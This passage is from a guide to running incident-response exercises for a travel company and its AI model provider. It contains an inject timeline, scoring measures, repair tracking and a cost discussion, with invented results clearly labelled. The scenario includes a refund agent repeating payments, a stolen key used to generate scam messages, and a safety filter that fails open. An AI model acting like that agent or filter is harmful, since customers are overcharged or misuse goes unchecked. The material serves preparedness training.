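Removing a person or tool tests whether the backup works. The best person to remove is someone whose role will run out of staff first, according to the company's staffing estimate. Controllers should remove only one person or tool at a time, or they won't know which absence caused a delay. The absent person can join the evaluators and note which of their own usual tasks nobody takes over.

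Another failure is worth adding only if it forces a new decision. Once everyone is busy, more failures only show that the company needs more staff, which it could have calculated without an exercise. Controllers should consider holding back further injects if players leave two in a row unanswered for 15 minutes. The planner should simplify the scenario if strong and weak teams get the same very low scores. Pescaroli describes a five-step model, developed with Needham-Bennett in 2021, that makes scenarios gradually more complex, starting with single, familiar threats.

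### A three-hour script

This functional exercise is for the travel company and the developer whose model the company uses. It combines all four kinds of failure in two unrelated pairs.

A cooling fault has stopped half of the developer's servers. The outage makes the travel company's refund agent misbehave. It receives errors that don't show whether payments went through, so it repeats some payments. Separately, a thief has used an employee's login to copy the travel company's key to the model, and is using the compromised key to misuse the model by writing scam messages.

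The travel company has seven players: the head of operations, two incident commanders, an engineer, a security investigator, a lawyer and a duty manager. The developer has six: an area commander, two incident commanders, an engineer, an abuse specialist and a lawyer. A ten-minute briefing starts at 09:00.

| Time | Inject | Expected decision | Common wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Both companies: half of all requests to the model are failing | Each opens an outage record with an owner; the travel company moves its sales assistant to a second provider | Waiting for the developer's status page to explain the fault |
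| 09:25 | Travel company: three customers have received the same refund twice | Disable refunds, open a second record and link it to the outage | Treating the complaints as an accounting error |
| 09:45 | Developer: requests using the travel company's key have risen tenfold | Read a sample, find the scam messages, phone the travel company and cancel the key | Assuming the company's software is retrying failed requests |
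| 09:55 | Developer: the safety filter is overloaded and lets some requests through unchecked | Make the filter refuse unchecked requests, and tell the outage team | Leaving it open to serve more customers |
| 10:10 | Travel company: someone abroad used an employee's login at 02:10 to enter the gateway | Suspend the login, freeze rebuilds, copy the gateway's memory and link the record to the misuse | Rebuilding the gateway to clear its errors |
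| 10:25 | Travel company: the engineer has to leave | A deputy takes over from written notes | Phoning the engineer with every question |
| 10:40 | Travel company: the thief also read the passport details of 1,200 customers in the EU | The lawyer records the time and puts the 72-hour deadline in the calendar | Waiting for a final count |
| 10:55 | Both companies: the developer's servers are working again | Keep the refund agent off, check its queue for repeated payments and test the model for 30 minutes | Reconnecting everything, so that queued refunds go out again |
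| 11:10 | Both companies: a journalist asks whether hackers caused the outage | Agree on a statement that contains only confirmed facts | Saying yes because both happened that morning |
| 11:20 | Both companies: the chief executives want a summary | List four incidents in two linked pairs, with an owner and next step for each | Closing the misuse record because the messages have stopped |

Play stops at 11:30, and the players spend the last half hour discussing what went well and what didn't. The wrong turns are guesses, though some resemble mistakes in the recorded cases.

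The controllers' version needs more detail. HSEEP recommends giving each inject a number, sender, recipient, delivery method, exact message, objective and space for notes. The recipient matters here because the 09:45 alert goes only to the developer's abuse specialist, so the area commander learns of it only if the specialist passes it on.

Controllers also need contingency injects, which give players another chance when they miss an important step. If nobody has read the suspicious requests by 10:15, a controller playing a victim could forward one of the scam messages to the developer. If players act earlier than expected, controllers should note the time and let play continue.

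At their own briefing, controllers go through the true causes, the list of injects and what they may tell players. Some controllers will play people outside the exercise, such as the journalist or the second provider's support staff. The scriptwriters should not normally be players. If a small company needs them to play, they must keep the plot to themselves.

Players should use test accounts and copied logs, so that cancelling the wrong key doesn't cause a real outage. HSEEP calls for marking exercise messages clearly and having a way to stop play if a real emergency begins. An AI company should also keep exercise messages away from any agent that reads staff chat, because the agent might act on an invented alert.

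### Scoring what players do

An exercise at Heidelberg University Hospital in Germany is a good model for objective scoring (von der Forst, Schaefer and colleagues, *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, 2026). Actors played 91 casualties of a boiler-room explosion. The organisers had decided in advance whether each casualty was red (in immediate danger of death), yellow (seriously injured) or green (slightly injured). Participating staff knew only the date of the exercise.

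Location tags recorded where patients went and how long each stage took. Nurses first sorted patients at a glance, then pairs of doctors sorted them again using a written procedure. The doctors put 52 of the 69 tracked patients in the correct category, and the nurses got 53 right.

The doctors classed eight red patients as yellow, a serious problem that the overall accuracy doesn't show. Von der Forst and colleagues report this as 11.6%, but that is a share of all 69 tracked patients. The organisers had planned for 30% of casualties to be red. If the tracked patients had the same mix, the doctors missed more than a third of those in greatest danger. An AI company should likewise avoid a single overall score, since handling a minor outage quickly doesn't make up for missing a theft.

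The individual results also showed that six of the seven yellow patients whom doctors classed as green were blast victims with bleeding from the ear. The hospital could add this injury to its training and written procedure.

Staff also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about six aspects of workload, including time pressure, effort and frustration. The average total was 66.7, and less experienced staff reported a heavier load. Von der Forst and colleagues compare this total with a typical range of 39 to 61 in medical studies, but their scores for individual items imply that it is out of 120, whereas the index normally runs to 100. Out of 100, Heidelberg's score would be about 56, which is within the typical range. An AI company could still use the questionnaire to help judge whether an exercise overwhelmed its players, provided that it uses the same scale each time.

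Five measures suit an exercise with several AI failures:

- Time to detect runs from the inject until somebody logs a possible incident.
- Time to assign an owner runs from that log entry until a named person accepts the incident.
- A wrong merge occurs when players treat unrelated failures as one incident.
- A missed report is a legal notice, or a warning to the other company, that players neither send nor schedule by the correct deadline.
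- Conflicting actions are pairs in which one action undoes or blocks another, or destroys evidence it needs.

Evaluators can take the times from logs and chat messages. Wrong merges and conflicts require more judgement, so two evaluators should count them independently and then compare their counts. HSEEP recommends targets that specify a task, its size and a time limit. In this exercise, one target could be to assign an owner to each of the four incidents within ten minutes of its detection.

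The table gives invented results for players who faced each failure alone in an earlier session and then ran the full script.

| Failure | Minutes to detect, alone | Minutes to detect, together | Minutes to assign an owner, alone | Minutes to assign an owner, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Misbehaviour | 8 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Misuse | 6 | 21 | 5 | 12 |
| Compromise | 8 | 11 | 4 | 23 |
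| Average | 6 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

In the combined session, the players also made one wrong merge, took one pair of conflicting actions and missed one report. The developer treated the scam requests as part of the outage for 21 minutes. At 10:18 the travel company's engineer rebuilt the gateway, which destroyed evidence the investigator needed when the strange login was discovered three minutes later. Nobody was responsible for handling the theft until 10:44, so nobody told the lawyer about the passport finding when it arrived at 10:40.

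Average detection time doubled, mostly because the outage hid the misuse. The outage itself took no longer to detect than before. The delay in detecting the misuse needs a different fix from the 23-minute delay in assigning an owner for the theft response, which occurred because both of the travel company's commanders were already busy.

### Turning scores into repairs

After the exercise, controllers and evaluators hold their own debrief to establish what happened. HSEEP recommends then tracing each problem to its root cause. Nobody took charge of the theft because the company had trained only two commanders and both were busy, so telling them to respond faster would not help.

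| Problem | Repair | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage hid the misuse | Add an alert based on what requests contain as well as how many there are | Developer's abuse specialist | 30 days |
| The theft had no owner for 23 minutes | Train the duty manager as a third commander | Travel company's head of operations | 60 days |
| The engineer destroyed evidence | Check for open security incidents before any rebuild | Travel company's engineer | 14 days |
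| Nobody told the lawyer about the passports | Add the lawyer to every alert about personal data | Travel company's investigator | 7 days |

HSEEP calls for tracking every repair until it is complete and then checking that it works. The company can do this check without repeating the whole exercise. It could start an outage in a short drill, send the 09:45 alert with different details, and see whether the abuse specialist finds the scam messages sooner.

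### Measuring what the combination adds

The invented scores don't show how much of the delay came from combining the failures. The players had already practised each failure alone, which may have made them faster in the combined session. They may also have been tired by then.

A better comparison uses pairs of teams matched for size, roles and experience. One team in each pair faces the four failures separately and then all together, while the other does the reverse. A coin toss decides which team gets which order. Planners need two versions of each failure, equally difficult but with different details, so that players can't rely on remembering the answers. Half of the pairs should get the first versions separately and the second versions together, and the rest should get the second versions separately and the first together.

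Suppose team A takes an average of 12 minutes to assign an owner when it faces the failures alone, and then 20 minutes when it faces them together. Team B starts with the combination and takes 24 minutes, then takes 8 minutes when it faces the failures alone. If the combination adds c minutes and practice saves p minutes in the second session, then:

c − p = 20 − 12 = 8

c + p = 24 − 8 = 16

The combination therefore adds 12 minutes, and practice saves four minutes. If every team had first faced the failures one at a time, practice would have reduced the measured effect by a third.

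The calculation assumes that both teams start out equally good and that practice helps equally in either order. Two teams are too few to rely on. If the added delay had a standard deviation of about 15 minutes across teams, 16 teams would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 12-minute effect. That is far fewer than the 80 teams in the trial proposed earlier, partly because each team is compared with itself. The earlier trial would instead test whether practising combinations prepares people better.

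Wrong merges need at least two failures, so the comparison can't use them. It works best for the two times and for missed reports.

The added delay could come from a shortage of people or from confusion about what is happening. To tell these causes apart, planners could give half of the teams an extra commander in the combined session. If those teams assign owners faster but still mistake the scam requests for retries, the company needs better detection as well as more commanders.

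### Cost, realism and false confidence

Many companies will object to the cost. A three-hour exercise with 13 players, two controllers and two evaluators would cost $5,100 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a tabletop. Another 60 hours of preparation would bring the total to $11,100, nearly three times what better scheduling saved the travel company in the earlier example.

More than half of that cost is preparation, so another shift could use the same script for about $5,100, provided nobody has leaked the plot. Heidelberg's hospital limits its costs by planning large exercises only every five years and running smaller ones about once a year. Adams and colleagues warn that following HSEEP correctly takes time and at least one person with formal training, so a small company may prefer to borrow a facilitator.

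The script is worth rehearsing even if four failures in one morning are unlikely, because it contains two plausible pairs, and running them together tests rules that the company would also need for a smaller overlap. Pescaroli and colleagues answer a similar charge of "crying wolf" by pointing to the large blackouts of 2003 in Europe and north-eastern America, which would look improbable as a planning scenario if only the trigger were changed. This argument is weaker, because the fact that some unlikely events happen doesn't justify preparing for all of them. A company with little time should rehearse one pair.

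Players may also dispute a scenario's details. To make their storm believable, Adams and colleagues used the forecasts for Henri, a 2021 storm that did little damage in Rhode Island. They kept its shifting track but multiplied the wind speed by 1.7 and the flood level by three. They concluded that players are less likely to challenge a scenario built on real storm data, although they had no comparison group. An AI company could start from one of its own past incidents and change the model, the date and the number of customers affected.

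False confidence is harder to prevent. A team may do well because it has seen a similar script, or because the company chose its best people. Heidelberg's participants were volunteers, and von der Forst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted more motivated or experienced staff and made the results look better. They also say there is limited evidence that such training works for hospital staff.

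It helps if the company draws players from the ordinary duty roster, changes the causes each time and includes at least one failure that players have not rehearsed. The company should also report every missed target, even if the players felt the day went well. In the Heidelberg exercise, staff gave their own teamwork 79.8% of the possible points, although doctors misclassified eight of the most urgent patients.

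After Adams and colleagues' first exercise, only one participant agreed that they were ready to use the new storm-planning tool in a real event. Most agreed after the second exercise, which involved different agencies. Neither result measures how well participants would perform. A company that tells customers or regulators about an exercise should therefore say who took part, which failures they faced, how long each decision took and what still needs fixing, instead of claiming to be ready for simultaneous incidents.
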